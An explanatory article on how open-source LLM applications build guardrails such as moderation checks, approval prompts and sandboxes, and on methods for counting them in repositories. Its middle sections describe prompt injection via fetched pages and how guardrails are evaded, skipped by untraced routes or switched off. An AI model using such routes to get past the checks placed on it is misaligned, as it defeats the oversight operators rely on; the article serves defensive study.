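# How open-source LLM applications implement guardrails: what their code shows

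## What is a guardrail in an LLM application, and where does it sit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text that produces text in response to a request. An LLM application is a program whose main function depends on calls to an LLM, such as a shop's support chat, a research assistant or an agent that edits code. The application is separate from the model, which often runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and from the libraries that developers use to build the application. Many projects publish the application's source code in a public repository, which stores the files and their change history online, so anyone can see which safety measures the developers wrote.

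Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, defined a guardrail as an algorithm that takes objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. They placed it between the user and the model. This placement fits a chatbot well, but it fits an agent less well because an agent's model can also call tools, which are functions that search files, send mail or run commands. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), input guardrails also inspect tool results and stored memory, and output guardrails also inspect tool calls. In this broader sense, a guardrail is any mechanism around the model, in the application or at the provider, meant to stop unwanted inputs, outputs or actions.

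The two most important kinds of guardrail are moderation checks and action controls. A moderation check screens text or images and can block, edit or flag them. An action control limits what an agent may do, for example with an approval prompt, an allow-list of permitted commands, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment where a command can do little damage).

### One message, from keyboard to screen

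Suppose a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into a shop's support chat. The earliest place for a guardrail is an input check, which runs before the message reaches the model. The program may compare the message with a keyword list, pass it to a guard model (a separate model that classifies text as acceptable or not), or send it to a moderation endpoint (a provider's web service that returns harm categories and scores). LibreChat, an open-source chat application that people can run on their own servers, has an option to use a moderation endpoint. According to LibreChat's *Automated Moderation* page, when the option is on, chat messages go to OpenAI's moderation service first, and LibreChat rejects a flagged message and tells the user to edit it. OpenAI's service returns a result object, and the application's code has to use that result to reject the message.

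Next the program builds the request by placing the customer's words after a system prompt, a standing text from the developers such as "You are a support assistant. Discuss only orders and deliveries." Then it sends the request to the model. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, use the term "LLM call site" for the place in the code where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. A system prompt can contain safety rules, but the model receives them as text in the same request as the customer's words.

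Two things can stop an exchange at the provider. The model may decline because it was trained to, or a provider-side filter, made up of separate classifiers that inspect the traffic, may intervene. A field in the response shows the application that the filter intervened. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the Claude API returns the stop reason "refusal" when its classifiers intervene in a streamed reply, and that some words may already have arrived by then. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter blocks a reply on Google's cloud service, it clears the reply's content field. A program whose developers didn't plan for these cases might show the customer half a sentence or nothing.

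If the model returns a reply, an output check can inspect it before display, for instance for another customer's e-mail address. Not every project has an output check. The *Moderation Guardrail* for Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, inspects only the user's message and lets every reply through.

Some guardrails run at the same time as the model call. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a "preflight" stage before the call, an "input" stage in parallel with it, and an "output" stage after it. A parallel check saves waiting time, but the model starts working before the check finishes. If the check fails, a plain chat wastes some computation, but the consequences may be worse when the model has tools.

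### Adding a tool

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its library for building agents, works through a case where the customer writes "Cancel order 123." The developers give the model a tool called `cancel_order` and mark it as needing approval. The model replies with a structured request to call that tool with the order number. The library records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending call with a saved state. Once the application approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes.

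An approval prompt appears after the model outputs a function call and before the function runs. A sandbox acts one step later, limiting which files and network addresses a command can reach once it has started, whoever approved it.

When the function finishes, its result goes back to the model as input. A result such as "Cancelled order 123" is harmless, but a web page or e-mail that a tool fetched may contain instructions that a stranger planted to steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Microsoft therefore offers four intervention points for agents on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For a model without tools, only the input and the output apply.

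In OpenAI's sample code, the loop that handles interruptions prints the name of each pending action and approves it on the next line. This is reasonable in a teaching example, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an approval step that approves every pending action without human review.

### Four sources of protection

When a support chat refuses a dangerous request, the customer usually cannot tell what stopped it. The refusal could have any of four causes, and a public repository shows much more about some of them than others.

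| Source of protection | Who sets it | What a public repository can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's developer | At most, which model the program calls |
| Provider's filters | The provider, with some choices left to customers | Filter settings that the code sends, and how the code handles a blocked reply |
| Application's own code | The project's developers | The checks themselves, in full |
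| Operator's configuration | Whoever runs a copy of the application | Switches, defaults and example files, but not the live values |

The two upper rows are easy to mix up. According to Google's *Safety settings* page, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default "due to the model's inherent safety", while protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. A repository whose Gemini calls contain no safety settings therefore relies on the model's training and the fixed protections. Developers who want the adjustable filters can set the thresholds in the app, as Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes, and those settings may then be visible in the code.

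An application on Microsoft's platform can have an active filter that doesn't appear in its repository. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to models, and only approved customers may turn guardrails off for the models Microsoft sells directly. An agent's own guardrail fully replaces the underlying model's, so the setting in effect may exist only in a cloud account.

The provider's layer can also be missing. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models served through an API come with some built-in mechanisms, such as content filters on input and output. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to add them itself. Since LibreChat can connect to many providers, the same code may run with a strict provider filter on one server and none on another.

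The operator's configuration is even harder to see from outside. LibreChat's moderation switch is an environment variable, a setting stored on the server, outside the code. The documentation's example value is `OPENAI_MODERATION=false`. According to LibreChat's *Environment Variables* page, the operator can also load the main configuration file from a path outside the project folder or from a web address.

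### How strongly a rule holds

Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. The shop could choose any of them for the support chat's rule never to cancel an order that has already shipped.

The rule is prompt-only if it appears only in the system prompt. No code checks that the model complies, so the model breaks the rule whenever it makes a mistake or follows injected text that contradicts the rule. The rule is code-checked if `cancel_order` looks up the order's status and returns an error for any order already on its way, so the rule fails only if the check has a bug. The rule is capability-bound if the assistant cannot cancel orders and can only forward requests to staff.

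Weng and colleagues hold that a capability-bound rule does not fail, which is true as long as the capability is really absent. An assistant without a cancellation tool can still cancel orders if it has a general command line and the password to the order database. The strongest level also has a drawback, since the shop's assistant now cannot cancel unshipped orders either. Some rules cannot be enforced in code at all, such as a rule that the model must reason carefully, because no lookup can determine whether it has.

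### When the check itself fails

Checks break. A moderation service times out, an access key expires, or a guard model returns a paragraph where the program expected one word. A fail-open design lets the content or action through in such cases, and a fail-closed design stops it. In code the difference can be as small as which word the program tests for:

```
verdict = check(message)    # "allow", "block", or no clear answer

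# fail-open: only a clear "block" stops the message
if verdict == "block": reject(message)
else:                  send_to_model(message)

# fail-closed: only a clear "allow" lets it through
if verdict == "allow": send_to_model(message)
else:                  reject(message)
```

While the check works, the two versions behave identically, so tests that never make the check fail will not tell them apart.

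*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of the prompts sent to coding agents. The filter fails closed, meaning that it blocks the prompt if the check times out (after ten seconds by default), the network fails, the reply does not parse or the verdict is unrecognised. It does so because a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. For a shop's support chat, it could be better to let messages through when the check fails, because a fail-closed check would make the chat unavailable whenever the moderation service is down.

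OpenAI's Guardrails library continues by default if a guardrail cannot run. This is fail-open behavior, but OpenAI calls it "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure", so the names are a poor guide to what the settings do.

A single check can also fail open in some cases and fail closed in others. STORM, an open-source research system, uses a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests an answer that begins with "Yes" or "No", but as Weng and colleagues show, the program tests only for a leading "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. If the program hits an error, however, the error handler in the same function rejects the topic.

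### Evaded, skipped, switched off

People tend to say that someone bypassed a guardrail when unwanted content or an unwanted action gets past it, but this can happen in three quite different ways.

A guardrail is evaded when it checks an input but fails to detect the problem because of how the input is written. For example, a keyword list misses a misspelt insult, or a guard model classifies a harmful request as safe because it is framed as fiction.

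A guardrail is skipped when the input or action takes a route that the guardrail does not cover. LibreChat's moderation option does not cover conversations on the hosted Assistants endpoints, a separate route to OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's agent library, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so neither runs for an agent in the middle. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) states the general principle that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed. For example, a gateway may relay and inspect an agent's requests to remote tools, but if the agent starts a program that opens its own network connection, that traffic does not pass through the gateway. *guardscope* labels such an action "bypassed", which we call skipped here, or "prevented" if a separate barrier,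 such as a network filter, blocks the connection anyway.

A guardrail is switched off when a developer, operator or user disables it, though the check itself may keep running. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product that checks agents' tool calls against a policy. In "observe" mode, the product logs denials but lets the calls go ahead.

A careful reader can often find routes that skip the check by tracing the source code. Evasion mostly shows up when someone runs the check on difficult inputs. When a check is switched off, this often happens on servers that outsiders cannot inspect.

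### Presence, adequacy and deployment

A reader can confirm that a check exists by finding it in the code. It is harder to judge whether the check is adequate, because that depends on what it ought to cover, which the code does not specify. Weng and colleagues observe that a missing check leaves no trace. Their example is Codewhale, a coding agent that runs text from a model's reply as Python code whenever the reply contains a certain marker. Codewhale checks only whether the reply contains code, not whether anyone approved running it. It also has no sandbox for that code, although the project's documentation calls the feature "sandboxed".

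A repository's code doesn't always show which guardrails run in a deployed copy. Weng and colleagues set aside as "not live" any defect that sits in dead code or needs a non-default setting to reach, and a reader who finds a guardrail should apply the same test. A filter may be off by default, and the operator may have turned it on or off, or edited the code without publishing the changes. Even if a repository has no moderation code, the product's provider may filter every message.

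## How can researchers find and count guardrails by reading repositories?

Researchers can find the guardrails in one repository by hand. To estimate how common guardrails are, they use repository mining, the systematic collection and analysis of source code, configuration, commits and issues from many public projects. For example, to estimate what share of open-source LLM applications have a moderation check, a team chooses the projects, finds code that might be a check and confirms that the program runs it. The team then labels each project, measures whether two people would give the same label, and corrects the total for its search tool's mistakes. An error at any of these steps can change the final percentage a lot.

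Security researchers have counted mistakes by analyzing code for over a decade. Egele, Brumley and colleagues built program-analysis tools for *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* to check how Android apps use cryptographic APIs, the ready-made functions for encrypting data. They found at least one mistake in 10,327 (88%) of the 11,748 apps that use these functions.

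The share of apps with "at least one mistake" is a broad measure that doesn't show how much harm the mistakes could do. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, noted that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of apps had not examined whether the findings were valid or severe, and analysed 936 open-source Java applications to investigate this. Guardrail counts can similarly overstate protection, because a project with a single keyword list on a single route can count as "guarded".

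### Choosing the projects

GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, has no category for LLM applications, so a study usually starts with search terms. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, searched for phrases such as "LLM agent", "coding agent" and "browser agent", and added projects from curated lists and related repositories. When they reran the searches in May 2026, they got 5,852 hits, including duplicates. They kept the 157 projects that had at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark), called a model, contained something to run or install, and let the model act, for example by editing files.

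Every filter changes which repositories the final percentage describes. Weng and colleagues required more than 5,000 stars and excluded plain chatbots and question-answering systems that only produce text. That exclusion makes sense for a study of agents, but a study of moderation would have to keep applications like the shop's support chat, because they are where one would most expect a moderation check.

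Guardrail libraries, tutorials and forks also skew the results. A guardrail library contains a lot of guardrail code but is not an application, so including it inflates the count. Tutorials often leave out checks to keep the example short, so including them makes guardrails look less common than they are in applications. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, so a study that includes forks may count the same filter many times.

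Telling real software from homework is difficult. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) started from a public dataset of 36,710 "engineered" projects, which a language model had separated from tutorials, homework and similar repositories. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) tested several LLM set-ups on a similar sorting task, and they matched the human labels for 66% to 88% of repositories. Many of the disputed cases were borderline, such as abandoned projects or software for a single event, for which the instructions didn't specify how much documentation or structure a "real" project needs.

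Selecting repositories that are easy to study also introduces bias. Dai and colleagues looked for repositories with enough material to examine, and Weng and colleagues looked for systems in which they could trace the model's inputs and outputs through the code. Both requirements are reasonable, since researchers can't study code they can't follow. But tidy, well-documented projects probably have more checks than messy ones, so percentages from such samples are probably too high for LLM applications in general.

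### Finding candidate checks

After choosing the projects, the team searches each one for signs of a moderation check. They can look for several kinds of sign, each of which can be misleading.

| Clue | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency file | A guardrail library in the list of required packages | The developers may have stopped using it |
| Import | A source file loads the library | The file may never call it |
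| API call | `client.moderations.create(...)` | A search for this text misses direct web requests to the same service |
| Configuration key | `OPENAI_MODERATION` | The switch may be off by default |
| Word pattern | `blocklist`, `profanity` | The word may be in a comment, or the list may hold network addresses |

Developers often wrap a provider's function in a helper, so a text search for that function finds the helper but none of the places that use it. Weng and colleagues used tree-sitter, a tool that parses source code into its grammatical structure, and followed wrapper functions from file to file. Their search produced 1,226 candidate places where a program might call a model. An LLM agent inspected every candidate, and human reviewers checked its decisions. After the team assigned the wrappers to the call sites they served, 496 call sites remained.

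The main choice in searching with word patterns is how broad to make them. Ghimire and Damian searched the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, looking for rules about which parts of a program may import which. Their broad pattern matched 1,645 sentences, of which only 22% were such rules. A stricter pattern, which required a restriction word and an import word in the same sentence, matched 952 sentences. It raised the share of real rules only to 28% and missed 29 of the 148 sentences behind the rules they ended up checking. They kept the broad pattern and sorted the results afterwards.

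Even a broad search pattern misses some rules, and Ghimire and Damian did not measure how many theirs missed compared with a full reading of every file. Searches for guardrails may miss more, because a check can be a line like `if score > 0.8: return None`, which contains no word that identifies it as a guardrail.

### Does the program run the check?

For each candidate, the team has to read the code in two directions. Reading backwards shows whether a real entry point, such as the route that receives chat messages, leads to the check under default settings. Reading forwards shows whether the result changes what the program does. In this example it doesn't:

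```
result = moderate(message)
write_to_log(result)
reply = model(message)     # runs whatever the result was
```

A detector that looks for moderation calls would mark this project as guarded, although nothing here can stop a message.

Research on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, shows how much this step can matter. An app should validate the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server, but developers can disable the validation. *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* scanned 13,500 Android apps and found 1,074 that were potentially vulnerable. It then manually inspected 100 popular apps from this group and confirmed that 41 were vulnerable. Because these 100 apps weren't a random sample, the 41% rate can't be extrapolated to the rest of the 1,074.

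In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide said suspicious code may be harmless because many developers include an option to turn off certificate validation in debug mode, and the app never runs that code in normal use. Reading such code can make an app look less safe than it is. Counting guardrails can lead to the opposite error, because a filter that runs only in a test mode makes a project look safer than it is.

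Running every application would settle some of these cases, but each needs its own set-up, keys and data. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it avoids that work and also covers paths that tests rarely exercise. However, researchers then have to judge from the code alone which paths actually run.

### Labelling by hand

Before labeling repositories, reviewers need a codebook, a written set of rules for what counts. The rules should cover whether a safety instruction in the system prompt counts as a moderation check, and whether a filter counts if it handles only images or is off by default. Reasonable people will disagree about these cases, and the percentage of repositories found to have a moderation check depends on how they are decided.

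A pilot round is a good way to find gaps in the codebook. When Ghimire and Damian had two LLM labellers judge whether 40 import rules held in the code, the labellers agreed on 78%. The disagreements came from situations that the codebook didn't cover, such as dependencies that developers declare only in build files. After the researchers added decision rules for these cases, both labellers relabelled the same 40 import rules and agreed on 95%. Some of that gain was to be expected, since the decision rules were based on the labellers' disagreements over those same import rules.

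*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller procedure. Two or three experts label a first batch together and write down their reasons as decision rules. They then label further batches independently. After each batch, they calculate their agreement, discuss the differences and update the rules. Once agreement has stayed above a target for two or three batches, one person may continue alone. A common target is 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff recommended discarding data below 0.667.

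Dai and colleagues did not calculate agreement between labellers because their categories were still changing while they labelled. They settled unclear cases by discussion. This is common when researchers are building a set of categories, but two people could still have labelled a sample independently using the finished categories. Without that check, it's hard to know how much the percentages depend on who read which repository.

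### Agreement when almost every label is the same

Percentage agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who label nearly everything "guarded" will agree most of the time even if they don't look at the code. Agreement statistics therefore subtract an estimate of chance agreement. When one label dominates, the result depends heavily on how the statistic estimates chance agreement.

Suppose two reviewers label 100 projects:

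| | Reviewer B: guarded | Reviewer B: unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: guarded** | 95 | 2 |
| **Reviewer A: unguarded** | 2 | 1 |

They agree on 96 of the 100. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, two widely used statistics, both have this form:

```
(observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Kappa estimates chance agreement by supposing that each reviewer hands out labels at random, at that reviewer's own rates. Both reviewers said "guarded" 97 times and "unguarded" 3 times, so:

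```
chance = 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418
kappa  = (0.96 - 0.9418) / (1 - 0.9418) = 0.31
```

On this estimate, random labelling would produce 94% agreement. The reviewers could therefore beat chance by less than six percentage points, and four disagreements remove most of that margin.

AC1 calculates chance agreement from how evenly the labels are spread. With two categories, it multiplies the average share of one label by the average share of the other and doubles the result:

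```
chance = 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582
AC1    = (0.96 - 0.0582) / (1 - 0.0582) = 0.96
```

The chance term in AC1 is largest when the labels split evenly and shrinks as one label becomes more common, while the chance term in kappa grows. If both raters call 48 projects guarded and another 48 unguarded, with the same four disagreements, AC1 and kappa are both 0.92.

The gap also appears in real data. Reviewers for Weng and colleagues judged whether short descriptions of what a piece of code should do were free of implementation details. Nearly all were, and the reviewers' agreement was 0.92 by AC1 but 0.33 by kappa. The study therefore uses AC1 as its main measure and also reports kappa.

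AC1 is the fairer summary of how often reviewers disagree, but it can be high even when they rarely agree on which projects are unguarded, which matters in a guardrail study. In the example, at least one reviewer gave the unguarded label to each of five projects, but both gave it to only one of them. A claim about unguarded projects would have little evidence to support it, despite an AC1 of 0.96. Publishing all four counts helps, as does having both reviewers label extra projects that look unguarded.

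### Correcting the count

Now suppose that the team's detector flags 30% of projects as having a moderation check. The team labels a random sample by hand and finds that the detector has a sensitivity of 0.60, meaning that it flags 60% of the projects that really have a check. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of the other projects unflagged. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, corrects for both kinds of error:

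```
true share = (flagged share + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
           = (0.30 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 - 1)
           = 0.25 / 0.55 = about 45%
```

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by treating the flagged projects as a mixture of correct finds and false alarms. If t is the true share of projects with a check, then 0.30 = 0.60t + 0.05(1 − t), so t is about 0.455. Out of 1,000 projects, about 455 have a check. The detector finds 273 of them and misses 182. It also wrongly flags about 27 of the other 545, so it flags 300 projects in total.

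A simpler correction is to check a sample of the flagged items and multiply the raw rate by the share that are real. Ghimire and Damian did this for file paths mentioned in instruction files. Their program could not match 5.3% of these paths to anything in the repository. In a sample of 180 unmatched paths, 42% were real errors, and the rest were mostly things like example paths or paths in a user's own project. The corrected error rate was therefore 2.2%.

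This method removes false alarms but doesn't correct for misses. Ghimire and Damian checked 100 claims that their program had accepted and found one that was wrong. One error is far too few to estimate a rate from, but accepted paths outnumbered missing ones by about 18 to 1, so a true rate of 1% would add almost a full percentage point to the 2.2%. The method would do much worse on the moderation detector. About 91% of that detector's flags are correct, so multiplying the raw 30% by 91% gives 27%, which is even further from the true 45%. A guardrail study therefore has to hand-check projects that the detector did not flag.

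The corrected figure also has its own uncertainty, which can be large. If the sensitivity of 0.60 came from 30 finds among 50 guarded projects, its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.72. Putting these two values into the formula gives true shares of 61% and 37%, before allowing for any error in the specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for the estimate and a way to divide the hand-labelling effort to narrow them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews of the same paper make similar points. It simulated the uncertainty by redrawing the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of results.

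In some situations the formula breaks down:

- **The detector is barely better than guessing.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.
- **The hand-labelled sample has too few cases of one kind.** In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero.
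- **The detector flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects at all in one setting. A weak detector that finds nothing gives almost no information about the true rate, so only independent human labels can help.

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. A detector tuned on Python projects may miss half of the checks in TypeScript projects. The team could estimate sensitivity and specificity for each language, but each estimate would then rest on fewer labels.

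### Using language models as labellers

Reading hundreds of repositories by hand is slow, so recent studies give much of the work to LLMs. Härtel tested this on four labelling tasks from earlier research, with 4,943 classifications in total. Some set-ups gave the model prepared material in a single prompt, while in others an agent explored the repository with shell commands. Neither approach was clearly more accurate, but agents had the practical advantage of never running out of context space on large repositories. Accuracy depended more on the task. It was around 90% for identifying the purpose of a commit but only 46% to 58% for deciding whether a changed line belonged to a bug fix.

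The test used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which are well behind current ones, so its accuracy figures are probably too pessimistic now. Härtel's check of the human labels is less likely to become outdated. Of 100 disagreements between the models and the original human labels, 37 showed that the human label needed updating, 40 came from ambiguous instructions, and in only 17 was the original label clearly correct. These labeling problems also matter for the correction formula, which uses the human labels as ground truth to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

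The models in Härtel's tests also rarely chose "unclear" as an answer. The human labels included 86 "unclear" cases, and one of the Claude agents chose that option for none of them. For guardrails, "unclear" is often the right answer, for instance when the answer depends on a server's private settings. Newer models may do better, but a study should test this by including some cases that cannot be decided from the code.

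A model may also label a popular application by its reputation rather than its code. Given little more than a repository's name, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told real projects from toy ones with 82% accuracy. One safeguard is to ask the model for evidence. Ghimire and Damian had a model propose each label with a reason that pointed to evidence such as a file and line, and a person then opened the evidence and made the decision.

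Two LLM labellers may agree because they make the same mistake, especially if, as in that study, they are the same model with different prompts. Baltes and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models as necessary but not sufficient. If LLMs replace human labellers, researchers must justify the choice and should check a sample against human experts. However, a reviewer who sees the proposed label first may be biased towards it. Having a few people label a subset without seeing the proposed labels would show how strong this effect is.

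*A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (De Martino, Castaño and colleagues, 2025) turns such advice into a guide with six stages and 23 smaller steps, based on 15 published studies and a survey of 22 researchers. In an earlier version of the guide, researchers revise the prompt until the model's labels agree with human labels to a set level. This is sensible if they measure the final error rates on different items, because error rates on the examples used to revise the prompt will be misleadingly low.

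Other researchers must also be able to repeat the labelling. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report model versions, settings and prompts, and recommend including an open model, since companies change or withdraw commercial ones. They cite a review of 85 LLM papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, but only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and the reviewers could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five.

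### From the repository to the deployed product

Even a perfect count of the checks in public code would differ from the share of deployed products that have them. Researchers can predict whether some of the differences would make an estimate based on public code too high or too low.

| What the repository leaves out | Likely effect on an estimate for deployed products |
|---|---|
| Private configuration | Either direction, since operators can switch checks on or off |
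| Changes in the hosted version | Either direction, though a company may well add filters to its paid service |
| Filters at the provider | Too low, because some products have protection that their code doesn't mention |
| Dead code and unused modes | Too high, unless the reviewers traced the live path |
| Unpopular and closed-source projects | Unknown, but probably too high if popular projects get more scrutiny |

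Dai and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that their sample has too many coding and browser agents to represent agents in general. They also caution that stars do not measure how mature a project's security is.

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot close this gap because its hand labels come from the same repositories. They measure how often the detector misreads the code, not how often a server runs something else. To learn about deployed products, researchers would have to send test messages to live services or get the settings from operators. A repository study can support a narrower claim, such as "45% of these projects, at the commits we read, contain a moderation check that runs by default".

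## How many applications have visible guardrails?

Most popular open-source agents have some visible control over what the agent can do. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many LLM applications have a moderation check. Three studies come closest to measuring how common guardrails are. One covers the repositories of 157 agents, another covers 89 applications of many kinds, and the third covers the public documentation of 30 deployed agents. They measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

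### Controls in 157 agent repositories

The largest of these studies, by Dai and colleagues, covers 157 agent projects with at least 100 stars each. Almost half (72) write or maintain software, and the rest include personal assistants, research tools and browser agents.

For each project, the reviewers recorded where the agent can act, which safeguards limit it, and which tests exist. They also recorded risky paths between these parts, such as one that could put a stored password in a tool's output. Every label had to point to something in the repository. Candidates came from automated search and LLM summaries, and people then verified them.

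The study labeled capabilities, such as running commands, separately from the controls on them, so it can report each control as a share of the projects with the matching capability. The table shows these shares for approval and for the control that the study treats as most direct. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect outside tools to a model.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | With approval or authorization controls | With the most direct control |
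|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged commands | 148 | 137 (93%) | Sandboxing: 103 (70%) |
| Files and workspace | 153 | Not listed | Sandboxing: 107 (70%) |
| Passwords, keys and other secrets | 155 | 142 (92%) | Secret management and redaction: 99 (64%) |
| Plugins and MCP servers | 144 | 135 (94%) | Plugin registration and configuration: 105 (73%) |
| Browser sessions | 119 | 110 (92%) | Limits on domains and browser data: 87 (73%) |

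The choice of denominator affects the percentage most for browser limits. The 87 projects with these limits are 55% of all 157 projects but 73% of those that can use a browser, and projects without a browser don't need them.

Of the 148 projects that can run privileged commands, 137 have approval or authorization controls and 103 have sandboxing. At least 92 must therefore have both, and at most 11 can have neither, so nearly every project has at least one of the two somewhere in its repository.

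The label "approval and authorization" is broad, so this finding is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets the label for applying an approval policy to shell commands. Cherry Studio, an application that connects to many model providers, gets it for requiring a token from programs that call sensitive parts of its local API. The token blocks unauthorized programs, but it doesn't make the agent ask the user before deleting a file. The study doesn't report how many of the 137 projects ask a person for approval and how many only authenticate a caller.

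The percentages also barely change between capabilities. Approval stays between 92% and 94%, and sandboxing is at 69% or 70% for commands, files and secrets. A count that records whether a project has a control anywhere, and separately which capabilities it has, would likely produce this pattern. If so, some of the 137 projects may have an approval step for plugins but none for commands. Dai and colleagues list inconsistent control across overlapping routes as a challenge in 152 of the projects.

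The labels mean that a mechanism is present, not that it works. For example, a repository with a sandbox setting gets the sandboxing label. Plugin registration is an especially weak safeguard because it mostly means that the project lists the servers and tools an agent can call. Listing tools makes them easier to review but doesn't make a dangerous tool safer.

A missing label means only that nothing in the repository matched the study's rule for that control. For hexstrike-ai, the reviewers recorded an API route that needs no login and can reach a command shell on the host machine, but no sandbox that matched the rule. An operator could still run the whole program inside a container, and the repository wouldn't show it.

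### Few projects test for attacks

Tests show whether developers check their own controls. Of the 157 projects, 137 have conventional tests, 95 have tests related to security or safety, and 78 have evaluations, benchmarks or similar material. Only 8 have tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) or other deliberate attacks.

Ninety-five projects have security or safety tests, and some of these tests are quite specific. Browser Use, a browser agent, tests that prohibited domains stay blocked even when login text in a web address might confuse the domain check. It also tests that it removes password fields from the page data it captures. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, tests whether the agent avoids destructive shell commands.

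Even 8 may be too high a count of the projects that test whether a model resists planted instructions. One of the 8, oh-my-claudecode, tests that the program rejects file paths that contain line breaks or point outside the permitted folder. This is useful, but it tests ordinary code and can pass without any model reading a malicious instruction. The count could also be too low, because companies may keep attack tests in private repositories.

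Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8% of affected projects lack prompt-injection or adversarial tests. The denominator is probably the 45 projects in which the reviewers recorded a path from untrusted content to an action, because 44 out of 45 is 97.8%. Forty-five is surprisingly low, because the study finds browser access in 119 projects and almost any web page an agent opens is untrusted content. The reviewers must have required more specific evidence to record a path, so 45 is better read as a minimum.

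None of the study's safeguard families covers content moderation. Secret redaction is the closest, but it removes passwords and keys from text, not abuse or dangerous instructions. An agent with no filter for harmful text could therefore score well in every row of the table.

### Logins and logs in 89 popular applications

*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader category, applications whose main function depends on an LLM, whether or not the model can take actions. A search for repositories with over 1,000 stars found 312 candidates. Removing model infrastructure, tutorials, projects without English documentation and other unsuitable results left 89, including coding assistants, tools that answer questions about documents, and résumé builders.

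This sample is closer to LLM applications in general, so it would have been useful for counting moderation checks, but none of the 17 attributes the researchers collected concerns content moderation. The study does provide a lot of information about who can use an application and what it stores.

All 89 applications support a single user, and 37 also support several users. The most common form of authentication, in 22 applications, is the user's own API key for a model provider. Fourteen use a subscription, six use passwords and four use single sign-on. Only one offers two-factor authentication. Counting API keys as authentication slightly overstates the applications' security, because a key identifies the user to the provider and charges the calls to their account, but doesn't by itself keep users' chats separate on a shared server.

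Twenty applications that can run local models have no access control. This may be reasonable for a program that one person runs on a laptop. Only two of the twenty support several users, and those are the clearest problem. The risk grows when someone moves a single-user program to a shared server, which is easy for the 22 applications packaged with Docker, a common tool for installing software on servers.

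Nine of the applications with a team mode (the paper counts 16 in one passage and 15 in another) give users different permissions according to their role. Even with roles for managing users, ChatGPT Web Share, which lets several people use one paid ChatGPT account, allows administrators to read conversations that users have deleted.

Thirty-two applications log users' questions or the model's answers, and 50 cache data to respond faster. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues state that 82 have caching, logging or both. Since 82 is 50 plus 32, this total probably counts applications with both features twice. Logs can help an operator discover misuse afterwards, but they don't stop a harmful message, and they create another store of private text to protect. Only 24 applications have an explicit statement about telemetry, the data a program collects about its use.

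The most informative result for moderation may be that 54 of the applications can use a model on the user's own machine, and eight can use only local models. When an application runs a local model, there is no provider's filter, and the study didn't record whether the application or its operator adds one.

### What the makers of 30 deployed agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documentation because repositories contain little information about commercial products. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025: twelve chat applications with tools, five browser agents and thirteen platforms for business workflows. Twenty-three are fully closed source. For the other seven, the annotators read documentation and readme files but did not analyze the code.

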